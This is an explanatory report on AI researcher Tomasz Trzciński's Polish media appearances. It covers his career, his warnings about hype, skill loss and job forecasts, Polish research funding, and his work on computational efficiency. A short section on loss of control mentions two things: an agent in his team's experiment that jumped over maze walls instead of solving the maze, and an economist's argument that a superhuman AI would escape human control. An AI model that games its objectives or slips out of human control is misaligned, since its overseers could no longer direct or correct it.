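# Tomasz Trzciński's interviews and podcast appearances in Polish media on AI

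## Who is Tomasz Trzciński, and where has he spoken about AI?

Tomasz Trzciński is a Polish computer scientist who works on computer vision, the branch of artificial intelligence (AI) in which machines interpret images and video. He is a professor at the Warsaw University of Technology, directs research and development at the IDEAS Research Institute, a state AI institute, and heads the Warsaw unit of ELLIS, a European network of AI researchers. Since at least 2019 he has talked about AI to Polish audiences at public events and on podcasts about careers, business and technology. His hosts have asked him about jobs, studying abroad, the dangers of AI, whether Poland can do world-class research, and whether a machine could be conscious.

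His employer and role changed over those years. In 2019 a podcast host introduced him as an assistant professor and the co-owner of a software company. By January 2024 he led a research group at a centre owned by a Polish government agency. In December 2026 he spoke as a director at an institute that reports to two government ministers.

### Training and academic career

Trzciński earned a double master's in 2010 from the Universitat Politècnica de Catalunya in Barcelona and the Politecnico di Torino, then a doctorate in computer vision in 2014 from the École Polytechnique Fédérale de Lausanne (EPFL) in Switzerland. He also worked at Telefónica in 2010, Qualcomm in 2012 and Google in 2013. These dates come from Sektor 3.0's speaker biography, *prof. dr hab. inż. Tomasz Trzciński*, which also lists visiting posts at Stanford in 2017 and at Nanyang Technological University in Singapore in 2019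 and 2024.

In 2019 Trzciński was an assistant professor in the computer graphics department of the Warsaw University of Technology. The university granted him his habilitation, the Polish qualification above the doctorate, in 2020. From 2020 to 2023 he was also an associate professor at the Jagiellonian University in Kraków, according to his profile at IDEAS NCBR, the state-funded research centre where he later led a group. He founded a computer vision laboratory in Warsaw and still leads it.

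Trzciński's biographies can be confusing to compare because "professor" in Poland can mean either a university post or a title conferred by the President, and a person can hold the post without the title. Trzciński held the post by 2022. President Andrzej Duda gave him the title, in technical computer science and telecommunications, in August 2024 (IDEAS NCBR, 2024). He was IDEAS NCBR's third full professor.

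Most of his research aims to reduce the computation that neural networks need, under a programme he calls zero-waste machine learning. He also belongs to ALICE, one of the large experiments at the particle physics laboratory CERN, and a 2016 Polish grant funded his work on using machine learning to check the quality of its data. According to Sektor 3.0, he and his team won a best paper award in 2025 at NeurIPS, one of the main machine-learning conferences. He therefore speaks as a specialist on AI's use of computing power and energy. The labour market and machine consciousness lie outside his research, and he answers hosts' questions about them as a well-informed engineer rather than an expert.

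### His posts and the interests that come with them

Tooploox is a Polish software company that does machine-learning projects for clients. AMLD's *Tomasz Trzciński*, an undated conference biography from his time as an assistant professor, describes him as a co-owner and chief scientist who led the company's team of machine-learning researchers and engineers. A podcast still introduced him as its chief scientist in October 2021. Sektor 3.0 names Tooploox among the companies that he "co-founded and led", along with Comixify, a startup that applies machine learning to video editing. It is unclear whether he still owns part of Tooploox or works for it in late 2026.

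A company like Tooploox benefits when other companies decide they need AI. It appealed to them publicly through *From day one to exit*, an English-language podcast for startup founders, which in July 2022 featured one of its own engineers on how a company can introduce AI. Trzciński gave his first three podcast interviews while at Tooploox, so he had a commercial reason to speak well of the technology in them. He later warned about AI hype, meaning public expectations that exceed what the technology can do. Someone who sells AI projects gains little by telling people to expect less of them, which makes the warning somewhat more credible.

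In June 2022 he also took on a public role at IDEAS NCBR, a company wholly owned by the National Centre for Research and Development (NCBR), the government agency that finances applied research in Poland. According to NCBR, the company's purpose is to raise the country's research potential in AI and the digital economy, partly by training research staff and bringing businesses and researchers together. Trzciński's group was the third to open there, after one on algorithms under Piotr Sankowski, who chaired the company, and one on digital currencies under Stefan Dziembowski.

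In the announcement by IDEAS NCBR (2022), Sankowski called recruiting group leaders one of the centre's biggest challenges. Trzciński said in the same announcement that his group was hiring team leaders, postdoctoral researchers and doctoral students, and he urged graduates in computer science and mathematics who were "just thinking about a doctorate" to apply. When he discusses whether a young Pole can have a good research career at home, he is therefore speaking as someone whose job included offering such careers. He has also studied or worked in Spain, Italy, Switzerland and the United States, so he is better placed than most to compare Poland with other countries.

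Trzciński has another reason to recruit as director of the Warsaw unit of ELLIS, a network that links machine-learning researchers across Europe through local units. The Warsaw unit dates from November 1, 2023, according to ELLIS Unit Freiburg's *Unit Warsaw*, and was the first in Poland. By February 2025 it had 13 researchers, two of whom, Trzciński and Sankowski, had become ELLIS Fellows in 2024. Fellow is the network's highest title. Fellows advise on strategy, supervise doctoral students and act as ambassadors for the network, according to IDEAS NCBR's *Tomasz Trzciński is ELLIS Fellow* (2024), so speaking well of ELLIS is part of the role. In a profile of the unit by ELLIS (2025), Trzciński said he wanted it to become "a lighthouse for sustainability and research excellence".

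His main post outside the university is now at the IDEAS Research Institute, a research establishment under the ministers of digital affairs and national defence. The institute is separate from IDEAS NCBR, which had become part of another NCBR company, AKCES NCBR, by January 2026. Sankowski chaired IDEAS NCBR in 2022 and, as ERC's *Piotr Sankowski* confirms, directs the institute. The ELLIS unit has also moved from IDEAS NCBR to the institute. Trzciński's entry in the network's directory, ELLIS's *Tomasz Trzciński*, gives his affiliations as the institute and the Warsaw University of Technology. In December 2026 the Polish Press Agency (PAP) identified him as director of the institute's Centre for Research and Development.

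Nearly all of this involves public money. The National Science Centre, which funds basic research in Poland, has awarded him at least three grants, in programmes dated 2016, 2021 and 2022. He led a team on a grant from the Foundation for Polish Science, and he serves both bodies as an expert. Microsoft's research laboratory in Cambridge funded one of his doctoral students in 2020. He is also one of three researchers who carry out the Warsaw unit's share of ELIAS, a project on AI and sustainability that the European Union funds through Horizon Europe, its main research programme. When he says that science needs steadier or larger funding, he speaks as both a grant recipient and an expert for the funders, and he would be among those who benefit.

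### The appearances

The known record runs from June 2019 to December 2026. Its five podcast episodes last a little over four hours together.

| Date | Programme or event | Length | Subject | Kind of text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 23, 2019 | *Stacja Zmiana*, episode 68 | 23 min | AI and drudgery at work; his career | Title and show notes |
| February 17, 2020 | *Biznes Myśli*, episode 75 | 53 min | Universities, business and machine learning | Title and show notes |
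| October 20, 2021 | *Podcast Stacja IT* | 61 min | Research and business | Title and show notes, with questions |
| January 12, 2024 | *Szerszy kontekst AI* | 38 min | Study abroad; research in Poland | Title and show notes, with questions |
| January 2024 | Horizon Europe Info Day, talk and panel | not given | Threats from AI; the ELLIS network | His words, quoted by IDEAS NCBR |
| March 5, 2025 | *To Bardziej Skomplikowane*, episode 13 | 72 min | Dangers of AI; consciousness | Title and show notes |
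| December 7, 2026 | Digital ministry consultation | not given | Forecasting energy prices | His words, quoted by PAP |

Podcast makers publish show notes to describe an episode and attract listeners. The notes are good evidence of the subject and sometimes of the questions, but weak evidence of the guest's answers. For example, the title of the *Stacja Zmiana* episode translates roughly as "Artificial intelligence will cut out drudgery". That may be Trzciński's own forecast or the host's summary of it, so anyone judging his predictions can't rely on the title alone.

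The early interviews were largely about his career in both science and business. *Stacja Zmiana* covered his path through science, how time abroad broadens people's outlook, and how AI is changing work. A week later, in an episode on holacracy, a way of running a company that hands power to its employees, the host named him as one of the two people who had drawn her to the idea. The *Biznes Myśli* episode covered where universities and business meet, and how a founder can build an innovative team that leaves him free for other work. Its notes describe him as extraordinarily talented and as someone who seems to hold the key to many complicated things. On *Podcast Stacja IT*, Łukasz Kobyliński asked which part of his education or employment had shaped him most. The conversations were friendly, and nothing in their descriptions suggests that a host challenged a prediction or asked about his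 commercial stake.

In January 2024 Trzciński appeared on *Szerszy kontekst AI* ("The wider context of AI"), a podcast that ELLIS counts as part of its Warsaw unit's public outreach. The podcast introduced him as director of that unit and a group leader at IDEAS NCBR. He answered practical questions for young scientists: how to choose a university abroad, what a network of contacts is good for, how research in Poland differs from research in the West, and whether Poland can do AI research at world level. Some of the likely listeners were people he might have wanted to hire.

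An October 2024 episode of the same podcast covers AI's energy use, a topic close to Trzciński's research. Its guests included Marek Magryś, deputy director of the Cyfronet computing centre in Kraków. Trzciński's participation is unconfirmed.

Trzciński's fullest quoted statement on the risks of AI comes from his talk at the Horizon Europe Info Day, organised by Poland's National Contact Point for EU research programmes. IDEAS NCBR (2024) published three passages from the talk, in which he named hype, mental laziness and exaggerated claims about job losses as the main threats. In the talk and in a panel with Maria Ganzha and Jacek Gralak, he also discussed the benefits of cooperation through ELLIS. The quotations are in English and the event was Polish, so the wording is probably a translation, and his employer chose the excerpts. They are still firmer evidence of his opinions than any of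 the podcast descriptions.

Trzciński's March 2025 interview on the podcast *To Bardziej Skomplikowane* ("It's more complicated than that") is the longest of the interviews and the one most clearly aimed at a general audience. It is also the only one of the five podcast episodes whose title puts the dangers of AI first. The host described a mix of excitement and fear about AI and asked whether these systems are really intelligent and whether they could be conscious. Trzciński had held his professorial title for about half a year by then.

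Trzciński's latest statement came on December 7, 2026, at an open consultation that the digital affairs ministry held on its plans for the following year. According to *Prof. Trzciński* (2026), published by PAP's science service, Nauka w Polsce, he said that Polish power generation is among the most polluting in Europe, and that a growing share of renewables without energy storage makes prices swing more widely. His institute's response is a set of AI models that forecast electricity prices on the day-ahead market, where electricity is traded for delivery the next day. He said the institute wants to release them for all European markets in 2027, and that they differ from competing models because they use only data available when the forecast is needed. The minister whose department held the consultation is one of the two who oversee the institute, so the occasion was hardly neutral. By the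 end of 2027, anyone will be able to check whether the institute has released the models for all European markets as planned.

No interview with him in the daily *Rzeczpospolita* was found, and the list above is probably incomplete. The longest conversations, in which a host could have pressed him, are represented only by other people's descriptions. The direct quotations come from PAP's report and from texts that IDEAS NCBR and ELLIS issued while he was representing them.

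## What does he say about AI hype, risks and jobs?

In excerpts IDEAS NCBR published from his January 2024 talk at the Horizon Europe Info Day, Trzciński named three main threats from AI: excessive hype, people losing the habit of thinking, and the belief that AI will eliminate half of today's jobs.

Trzciński warned that hype about AI could lead to public disappointment, which would leave research short of funds.

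He also worries that people carried along by the hype get used to not having to think and lose abilities they no longer practise. As an example, he said that "some Google Maps users cannot read the map." In the long run, he said, laziness and a lack of intellectual discipline may harm humanity as a whole.

Trzciński called the forecast about half of all jobs "media disinformation" and feared it would influence people drawn to supposedly "dying" professions, such as law and teaching. He advised people who are really good at something and passionate about it to pursue it, however AI progresses.

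All of these harms arise when people react to AI by expecting too much, practising too little, or believing a bad forecast. None requires a malicious user or a system that behaves in ways its makers did not intend.

As AI improves, his warnings about hype and jobs should lose some of their force, because disappointment and exaggerated job forecasts arise when a technology is weaker than its reputation. His warning about thinking should gain force, because people lose skills when they rely on technology that works. Few people would give up maps for an unreliable navigation app, for example.

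### Hype and research funding

General-purpose models can do far more at the end of 2026 than they could when Trzciński gave his talk in January 2024, so some expectations that looked inflated then no longer do.

Trzciński's own later work on reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error from rewards and penalties, is a small example of overcoming an accepted limit. The neural networks used for this typically had two to five layers, because training broke down when researchers added more. In Science in Poland's *Leap in AI development. Polish researchers break impasse in reinforcement learning*, he recalled a consensus that such models had to be shallow and "nothing could be done about it".

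A team led by Benjamin Eysenbach of Princeton, with Trzciński and his doctoral student Michał Bortkiewicz, then trained networks of up to 1,024 layers using techniques from self-supervised learning, in which a model learns the structure of its data through auxiliary tasks. In simulated navigation, the deeper networks completed more than 50 times as many tasks. The specialists had agreed on a limit and were wrong about it, though simulated mazes are a long way from general intelligence. Anyone who warns that expectations exceed what AI can do has to judge its limits, which is evidently hard even for people who build it.

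Trzciński described the result to the Polish Press Agency as a small change leading to "enormous, groundbreaking achievements". The paper was one of five to win an award at a conference with more than 20,000 submissions, so he had good reason to be pleased. He had blamed the media for exaggerated claims about jobs, but researchers also raise expectations when they use the sort of language that journalists turn into headlines about leaps in AI.

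Evidence of the loss of research funding he feared is harder to find. The number of submissions to that conference suggests that the field is crowded, but it doesn't measure funding. Trzciński did complain in the same interview that Poland spends too little on science, though he was comparing it with other developed countries and did not blame disappointment with AI.

Poles have also become more afraid of AI. Rzeczpospolita's *Sztuczna inteligencja budzi strach nad Wisłą. Polacy obawiają się nie tylko zwolnień* (2026) reports that, in a Pew Research Center survey, the share of Poles who feel mainly anxious about AI in daily life rose from 37% to 45% in a year. This fear is different from disappointment, since people who think a technology doesn't work have little reason to become more afraid of it.

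The best support for Trzciński's warning comes from the financial markets. Bendyk (2026), in *Jak poskromić AI* ("How to tame AI"), an article for the weekly *Polityka*, described AI as living on credit and inflating a huge investment bubble, and asked whether the bubble would burst and cause a global economic crisis. In Puls Biznesu's *AI zabierze nam pracę albo emerytury. Ekonomistka ostrzega przed dwoma scenariuszami* (2026), the economist Daniela Gabor of the University of London said that pension funds depend heavily on shares in the largest technology companies and could lose money in a crash.

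This mechanism differs from the one Trzciński described, because investors can lose money on a technology that works if they paid too much for it. But a crash could still reduce both company and public funding for research. AI research lost funding after inflated promises in the 1970s and again around 1990, periods that researchers call AI winters. Trzciński could also reply that expectations have risen along with capabilities, so the gap between them may be as wide as ever. He didn't say when the disappointment would come, so his warning is hard to refute and of limited use as a forecast.

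### Losing the habit of thinking

Google Maps shows how people can lose a skill, but it is a weak example of harm. Someone who can't read a map still arrives if the phone works. The harm comes when the app fails or gives a wrong answer that the user can no longer recognise. Trzciński did not name a skill whose loss would endanger humanity, and it is unclear from "some users" how many people he meant or whether they could ever read a map.

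Przemysław Biecek, who directs the Centre for Credible Artificial Intelligence at Trzciński's university, has described the danger more specifically. In an autumn 2025 interview with Science in Poland, *AI ‘hacks our thinking system' to appear correct, warns expert*, he said that AI models become extremely persuasive because they learn what convinces people, and that their makers package the answers to look correct. He said that even specialists then "lose their vigilance" and make mistakes they would otherwise avoid, which he considered especially risky in medicine and defence.

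People using a map app usually discover a bad route once they are on the road. A chatbot's wrong answer can be harder to spot because it can sound as confident as a right one, and the chatbot may also flatter the user for asking. Biecek's concern therefore makes Trzciński's more serious, since people who have stopped practising a skill are also the least able to notice the error.

However, the two men are talking about different failures. A doctor who accepts a bad suggestion from an AI system has been careless once, and might still read the scan correctly without help. To show that a skill has decayed, a study would have to test people without the tool, before and after a long period of using it, and compare them with similar people who never had it. Neither Trzciński nor Biecek cited such a study. Their remarks are informed opinion, and don't establish how fast people lose skills, which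 skills go first, or whether practice brings them back.

They also differ about where the problem lies. Trzciński talked about laziness and discipline, which puts the burden on the user, while Biecek looked at the product. He observed that ChatGPT cannot distinguish between doing homework with a child, helping a scientist compile results and making someone a funny picture, and that one design can't fully suit all three. A child who is meant to be practising needs a different kind of help from a scientist who mastered the task years ago. If Biecek is right, appeals to self-discipline won't be enough, and developers will have to build tools that sometimes make the user do the work.

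Some of Biecek's evidence that models don't understand the world is out of date for the models of late 2026. He said that a person who sees a tail sticking out of a cupboard knows there is a cat inside, while an AI does not. He also described a model that correctly counted three letters "r" in "strawberry" and then gave the same answer when asked how many strawberries are in the letter "r". His point about vigilance still holds, because people have less reason to check a system that is usually right, and its remaining errors are easier to miss.

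Trzciński was worried about the habit of thinking, which is broader than any single skill. This is his best answer to the objection that people have always handed skills over to machines and have often been better off for it. Few of us regret being unable to do long division quickly. But while a navigation app replaces practice in one activity, a general-purpose AI system can replace it in writing, calculation, planning and argument at once, leaving fewer occasions to keep up the habit. This seems to me the most durable of his warnings, although he supported it with little more than an anecdote.

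### Drudgery, law and teaching

Trzciński's earliest known interview on AI and work is the June 2019 episode of *Stacja Zmiana*. According to its title, AI will cut out drudgery, and according to its description, AI is forcing people to change how they approach their work. In 2024 he rejected the idea that AI would eliminate half of all jobs.

The two positions are compatible, since a lawyer who no longer has to sort documents by hand has less tedious work but still has a job. There is no sign that his view changed between 2019 and 2024, though an episode title is weak evidence of his view in 2019.

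Trzciński's position has changed less than the technology has. Jakub Growiec, an economist at the SGH Warsaw School of Economics and an adviser at Poland's central bank, discussed the effect on jobs in *Świat ery AGI* ("The world of the AGI era"), a 2025 interview with Obserwator Finansowy in which he spoke for himself and not for the bank. Citing research by Tyna Eloundou of OpenAI and her colleagues, he said that generative AI is useful both for routine tasks and for creative and analytical work that only highly paid specialists used to do. He rejects the assumption, natural in 2019, that machines would take the dull work and leave people the interesting part. If he is right, a job is no longer safe from automation just because it isn't routine.

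Growiec's argument about employment depends on whether AI is a complement, which makes workers more productive but still needs them, or a substitute, which does the work alone. In 2025 he still regarded AI as a complement to mental work, which he thought explained why it had done so little for economic growth. He expected that to change soon, perhaps in 2027, as *AI 2027* had forecast, or around 2032, as the forecasting community Metaculus predicted.

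He argued that once AI can replace mental work, people will be able to compete with it only on price, and would quickly lose because software, unlike people, can copy itself. Office, analytical, creative and managerial jobs would go first. Manual work that varies from day to day would last longer, at least until there were enough suitable robots. Eventually the economy would no longer need human labour, and world output might double about every two years, compared with growth of 2–3% a year over the past century.

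On that account, Trzciński's reassurance holds only as long as AI remains a tool. Growiec accepts that, if it does, change will be gradual and governments can manage it with targeted regulation. So the two men may disagree less about how AI was affecting jobs in 2024 than about how long that situation will last. In the remarks IDEAS NCBR published, Trzciński gave no reason to think it will last through the career of a student who starts law school now.

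His career advice is stronger than his forecast. Even in Growiec's scenario, where AI takes over all mental work, a student would gain little by giving up law for another desk job. Growiec also expects that people would then do mental work only if they were willing to do it unpaid, which would leave passion as one of the few reasons to choose it.

Law and teaching may also have some protection of their own. Growiec lists it as an open question whether consumers' preferences or institutional barriers will keep people working in some professions. Courts could insist on human advocates, and parents on human teachers, even where a machine would do the job just as well.

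The word "regardless" is the weak point in the advice. A profession can survive and still hire far fewer beginners, and a student who has to borrow money or support a family needs to consider that. Talent and enthusiasm are good reasons to choose a career, but information about the job market is still relevant.

The belief that worried him is widespread in Poland. The Pew survey that Rzeczpospolita covered in September 2026 found that 59% of Poles expect AI to cause a significant loss of jobs, while only 2% expect it to create new ones. The newspaper noted that the fear is visible among the young, who are choosing professions. However, "significant" may mean much less than half, and the figures do not show that anyone has turned away from law or teaching because of this fear.

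Neither opinion surveys nor scenarios can settle what will happen to employment. Biecek is sure that AI is not a passing fad, but said it was unclear how the labour market would react. Gabor expects AI to displace some workers if it lives up to its promise. Interia Biznes' *AI uczyni nas bogatszymi* ("Will AI make us richer?") covers scenarios by the AI company Anthropic in which the economy grows without a proportional improvement in the labour market. That outcome would hurt workers even if most kept their jobs, but it is left out of a debate about whether half of all jobs will vanish.

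Trzciński was right to be suspicious of a round number given without a date or definition. Headlines often fail to distinguish jobs in which AI could do many of the tasks from jobs that employers will abolish. But "disinformation" is too strong a word for the general idea that AI may replace a large share of human work. Growiec argues for a more extreme version of that idea. Half of all jobs had not disappeared by the end of 2026, but that doesn't disprove the forecast, which was less than three years old and had no deadline.

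### Loss of control, and the question of consciousness

Trzciński has clearly addressed one harm from AI itself in public, its energy use, which is the subject of Science Business' *Warsaw hub aims for ‘lighthouse role’ in AI energy efficiency* (2024). None of his quoted statements deals with criminals or governments misusing AI, people losing control of it, or misaligned systems, which pursue goals their makers did not intend.

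In May 2023 he joined "The friendly side of AI", a panel for journalists and opinion leaders. According to IDEAS NCBR (2023), the main topic was using AI to solve social problems. The other participants included experts from the Panoptykon Foundation, which campaigns against surveillance, and NASK, a state research institute that works on cybersecurity, and they may well have raised misuse too.

He had the most time to discuss other dangers in the March 2025 episode of *To Bardziej Skomplikowane* on threats and consciousness. The episode's description doesn't include his answers, so we can't conclude from the 2024 talk that he dismisses the risk of losing control.

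That episode paired threats with consciousness, but Growiec thinks an AI system more capable than people could destroy humanity without being conscious or hating anyone. It would only have to pursue its goals very effectively and come into conflict with people over energy, raw materials or water. He considers it unrealistic to expect people to permanently control a machine that is more intelligent and thinks faster than they do. The outcome would then depend on whether its goals match humanity's long-term welfare, and he sees no solution to that problem in sight. He wants the race to build such systems stopped until someone finds one.

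After the award for his team's paper, however, Trzciński told the Polish Press Agency that he would like its methods to lead to AI models that "can self-improve", for example by generating new ideas and taking science forward. Growiec raises a closely related possibility, that AI could contribute substantially to AI development and so set off a feedback loop, but he sees this as one of the ways in which progress could outpace any attempt to make AI safe.

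In one of the paper's experiments, a network with 256 layers learned to jump over the walls of a maze instead of finding its way around them. Trzciński called solutions like this "new" and "creative", and they are harmless in a simulated maze. But researchers who study misaligned AI worry about systems reaching their goals in ways that people might not have expected, and this is a simple example. The Science in Poland article doesn't mention this concern.

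In Trzciński's defence, the 2024 quotations are only excerpts, and he may have said more about risk in the talk itself. Self-improvement can also mean something modest, such as a model that refines its methods on a task that people set and check. Growiec is an economist, and in the interview he mostly asserts rather than shows that a less intelligent party can't keep control of a more intelligent one.

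Trzciński could also point out that talk of catastrophe may be hype. Interia Biznes' *Zagłada ludzkości czy marketingowy chwyt* ("The destruction of humanity or a marketing ploy?"), from November 2026, reports that some experts think AI companies issue such warnings as marketing. The warnings do make a company's product sound powerful. But this explanation doesn't fit Growiec, an academic and central bank adviser who is calling for a halt to the race. A company's motives for issuing a warning also don't determine whether it is true.

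Biecek also worries about how AI systems behave, but he doesn't go as far as Growiec. He expects Poland to benefit greatly from AI, yet he says that "we need to teach AI not to harm us". He means harms he considers rare but real, such as chatbots whose flattery contributes to psychosis and algorithms whose recommendations lead some young people into depression. Better habits among users might prevent some of these cases, but the systems are also part of the cause, and Trzciński's three threats don't include that.

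## What does he say about doing AI research in Poland?

Trzciński thinks Polish AI researchers can compete with the best in the world. When ELLIS opened its Warsaw unit in November 2023, he pointed out that teams at IDEAS NCBR had qualified for the leading conferences on AI and cryptography within two years of the centre's founding. Emerging Europe's *The Warsaw AI research hub aiming to bridge the gap between academia* quotes him as saying that in the development of AI, "we are no longer behind the world leaders". He discussed the same question on the podcast *Szerszy kontekst AI* two months later, but the episode's description doesn't include his answer, so the November statement is the best guide to his view.

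Conference papers are modest evidence for such a large claim. The biggest AI conferences accept thousands of papers a year, so acceptance shows that a group meets the international standard, but many groups do. The award for his team's 2025 paper on very deep networks is much stronger evidence. But a Princeton researcher led the work, so the award is better evidence of what Polish researchers can do with a strong partner abroad than of what Poland can do alone.

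That fits the January 2024 episode on study abroad, which also covered why it is sometimes worth "knocking yourself off balance". Good papers also reflect ideas more than resources. Training the largest models takes more computing power and money than university groups have, in Poland or almost anywhere else.

### What Poland gets from ELLIS

Trzciński's main argument for ELLIS is that it connects researchers who would otherwise work apart. In the ELLIS (2023) announcement, he called the Warsaw unit a "vital connector" between the AI research communities of Western and Eastern Europe. It was the network's 41st unit and one of the few in the region.

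In July 2024 he also told Science Business that Poland's membership helps when the network applies for EU grants, because Horizon Europe sets money aside for "Widening" countries, whose research performance the EU wants to raise. That status seems to conflict with his claim eight months earlier that Poland was no longer behind. Both can be true if Poland has a few excellent AI groups within a weak national research system, which is probably the case.

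Trzciński said that the new unit had to earn the trust of the others by matching or exceeding the quality of their research and by working with them. The cooperation has continued, though its scientific results are harder to measure than its meetings. According to ELLIS, coordinators from across the network met in Warsaw in October 2026, and researchers from the Warsaw and Berlin units held a two-day workshop in Berlin the following month.

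He also wanted more foreigners in Warsaw and said he was looking for doctoral students "from all around the world". At one point IDEAS NCBR employed more than 100 researchers, including over 40 doctoral candidates, but these figures don't show how many came from abroad.

### Companies as partners and as funders

Trzciński was already combining research with business when he discussed doing so on *Biznes Myśli* in 2020 and *Podcast Stacja IT* in 2021. He later told Science Business that a strong focus on applied research set the Warsaw unit apart. The unit operated as a company, which made it easier to work with industry, and it sought funding and data from its business partners. Two of these were Wellbee, an online mental health platform, and Livespace, which makes customer relationship software. The unit worked with both as part of grants from the European Research Council (ERC), so public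 money supported even its work with industry.

Private money is even scarcer for more basic research. In a podcast from the National Science Centre (NCN, 2026), the economists Joanna Tyrowicz and Łukasz Woźny discussed the near absence of private investment in basic research in Poland, which sets it apart from the most developed countries. Companies have less reason to pay for a general method that competitors can read about in a journal than for a tool they can use next year. Closer ties with business could therefore help Trzciński's applied projects a great deal while leaving the basic research dependent on the state.

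### Public money and the fear of an exodus

Trzciński has complained that Poland spends too little on science compared with other developed countries. Sankowski, his director at the IDEAS Research Institute, estimates in Poland Insight's *Polish Scientists Call for Budget Revision as Funding for Science in 2026* that government spending on science is 1.02% of GDP, down from 1.27% in 2005. Marek Konarzewski, president of the Polish Academy of Sciences, said in the same article that the 2026 science budget was slightly larger than the previous one but flat after inflation.

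The article calls 1.02% the lowest level this century "in real terms", which is misleading. Poland's economy has roughly doubled since 2005, so a budget that fell from 1.27% to 1.02% of GDP still grew by more than half after inflation. The figures probably also include university teaching, since all Polish spending on research and development, public and private, came to well under 1% of GDP in 2005. They support the complaint that science has become a lower priority for the government, but they don't show that researchers have less money than twenty years ago.

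Much of the argument has been about the National Science Centre (NCN), which has funded Trzciński and several members of the Warsaw ELLIS unit. In autumn 2024 its council asked for an extra 300 million zlotys for 2025 and steady increases after that. Scientists who had won awards from the weekly *Polityka* supported the request in a letter published by NCN (2024). They wrote that NCN grants had strengthened the CVs of young researchers who later won ERC grants, and that without more money talented people would leave science. The leaders of the scientific council at IBB PAS (2024), a biochemistry institute of the Polish Academy of Sciences, warned that frozen funding would cause an exodus, especially of young scholars.

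The complaints continued the following year, when an open letter to the president, the prime minister and the speakers of parliament gathered more than 6,200 signatures in about two weeks (University of Warsaw, *An appeal for research funding in Poland*, 2025).

The people giving these warnings depend on research funding, and their warnings are predictions, not counts of scientists who have left. They also describe departure as a loss, but Trzciński studied or worked in four other countries and then built a laboratory in Warsaw. His career suggests that a country can gain from sending its researchers abroad, provided they have a reason to return.

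IDEAS NCBR was meant to be one such place. When his group opened there in June 2022, Trzciński told IDEAS NCBR that the group's research topics would attract talented young scientists from around the world. He pointed to how interesting the work was and to its environmental purpose, but didn't mention pay, which a graduate choosing between a doctorate and a software job would also want to know about.

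### Doing more with less computation

Researchers who can't afford to train the largest models have good reason to look for cheaper methods. Trzciński's answer is zero-waste machine learning, in which his group tries to reuse what a model already has. Most other work on efficiency compresses models or limits the resources available to them. IDEAS NCBR divides the zero-waste work into three parts.

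One part is using partial information available when the model runs. If a system has data showing that a photo was taken on a beach, it can use less computation to identify the objects in it, because a surfboard is much more likely than a snowplough. Another part is continual learning, in which a model keeps knowledge from past training as new data arrives. Ordinary networks tend to lose old skills when they learn new ones, a problem called catastrophic forgetting, and retraining them from scratch is expensive.

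The remaining part is reusing computations from earlier steps, as early-exit networks do. A neural network normally passes every image through all its layers in sequence, however easy the image is to recognise. An early-exit network has small classifiers attached to some intermediate layers. Each classifier assigns a probability to every possible answer, and if the highest probability passes a set threshold, the network returns that answer and skips the remaining layers.

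Suppose a network has 12 layers and 60% of images leave after layer 4. The average image then uses 0.6 × 4 + 0.4 × 12 = 7.2 layers, 40% fewer than the full network. The real saving would be smaller, because the extra classifiers also need computation, and because chips usually process images in batches and may have to wait for the slowest one. A lower threshold reduces computation further but lets through more wrong answers, since a classifier can be confident and wrong.

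For the other 40% of images, a standard early-exit network discards the probabilities that the classifier at layer 4 has already produced and carries on. Trzciński and colleagues in Kraków and Warsaw developed a method called Zero Time Waste, which uses these probabilities. It appeared in 2021. *Zero Time Waste in Pre-trained Early Exit Neural Networks* (Wójcik, Przewięźlikowski, Szatkowski et al., 2023), with Trzciński as the last author, extended the method.

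The method gives each classifier the output of the one before it as an additional input. It then combines the answers of all the classifiers so far by multiplying their probabilities, with weights that the network learns in training.

Suppose the threshold is 90%. The first classifier gives a picture a 70% chance of being a cat and 30% of being a dog, and the second gives 80% and 20%. Neither reaches the threshold alone. With equal weights, multiplying the probabilities gives 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56 for the cat and 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06 for the dog. The cat's share of the total is 0.56 / 0.62, or about 90.3%, so the network can stop at the second classifier. This calculation treats the two answers as independent evidence, but both come from the same network and tend to share mistakes, which is why the weights matter.

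In the team's experiments, Zero Time Waste balanced accuracy and running time better than other early-exit methods. The result was useful for the networks of its day, but it doesn't transfer easily to today's language models. These models write text piece by piece, and each new piece depends on stored results from every layer for the earlier pieces. If the model skipped some layers for an earlier piece, the results from those layers are missing.

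Trzciński has also pursued the idea in particle physics. In his NCN grant summary, *Dynamiczne sieci neuronowe dla efektywnego uczenia maszynowego* ("Dynamic neural networks for efficient machine learning"), he proposed networks that adapt their internal connections to the available computing resources. He planned to test them on the ALICE experiment at CERN and build them into its computing systems. The test is demanding because ALICE records petabytes of data an hour, and collisions continue even if the software hasn't finished processing the previous batch.

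Trzciński argues that efficiency also matters commercially. He told Science Business that start-ups must use resources well to compete with the United States and China, and that deliberately limiting energy use leads to more creative solutions. But richer laboratories can apply the same published methods to far more hardware, so efficiency lets a Polish group do more with its budget but may not narrow the gap between them.

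His own best-known result also weakens the case for frugality. The paper that won the 2025 award improved performance by making networks much deeper, and every added layer needs more computation. This doesn't really contradict his position, since those networks were small by the standards of commercial language models and a researcher can study both deeper networks and ways to save computation. But spending more on computation often works, which is why it is hard to persuade people to use less.

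### How much energy does AI use?

Trzciński compared the growth of AI models to the American car industry between the 1930s and 1950s, when manufacturers fitted ever larger engines. He told Science Business that he would like the Warsaw unit to set standards for energy efficiency, so that people could compare AI models as easily as they compare washing machines in a shop.

The idea is sensible but harder to carry out for AI models than for washing machines. Testers can run a washing machine on a standard load, but the energy an AI model needs depends on the length of the question and answer, the hardware, and how many users share that hardware at once. A model that uses little energy per answer may also need several attempts to get the answer right. A fair label would have to measure the energy needed to complete a given task to a given standard.

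Such figures go out of date quickly. One example is in the description of the October 2024 episode of *Szerszy kontekst AI*, which cites the International Energy Agency for the claim that a ChatGPT query uses about ten times as much electricity as a Google search. There is no evidence that the figure came from Trzciński.

The comparison was based on an estimate of about 3 watt-hours for a ChatGPT query and Google's 2009 figure of 0.3 for a search. In early 2025 the research group Epoch AI estimated that a typical ChatGPT query used about 0.3 watt-hours. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, gave 0.34 that June, and in August Google reported 0.24 for the median text prompt to its Gemini assistant. By these figures, a short question to a chatbot uses about as much electricity as the old estimate for a search.

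That doesn't make Trzciński's concern obsolete, because total energy consumption can rise even as efficiency research reduces the energy used per query. Processing a long document, following a long chain of reasoning or running an agent for hours can use many times more energy than answering a short question. People may also ask for more answers if they become cheaper.

### The dispute over IDEAS NCBR

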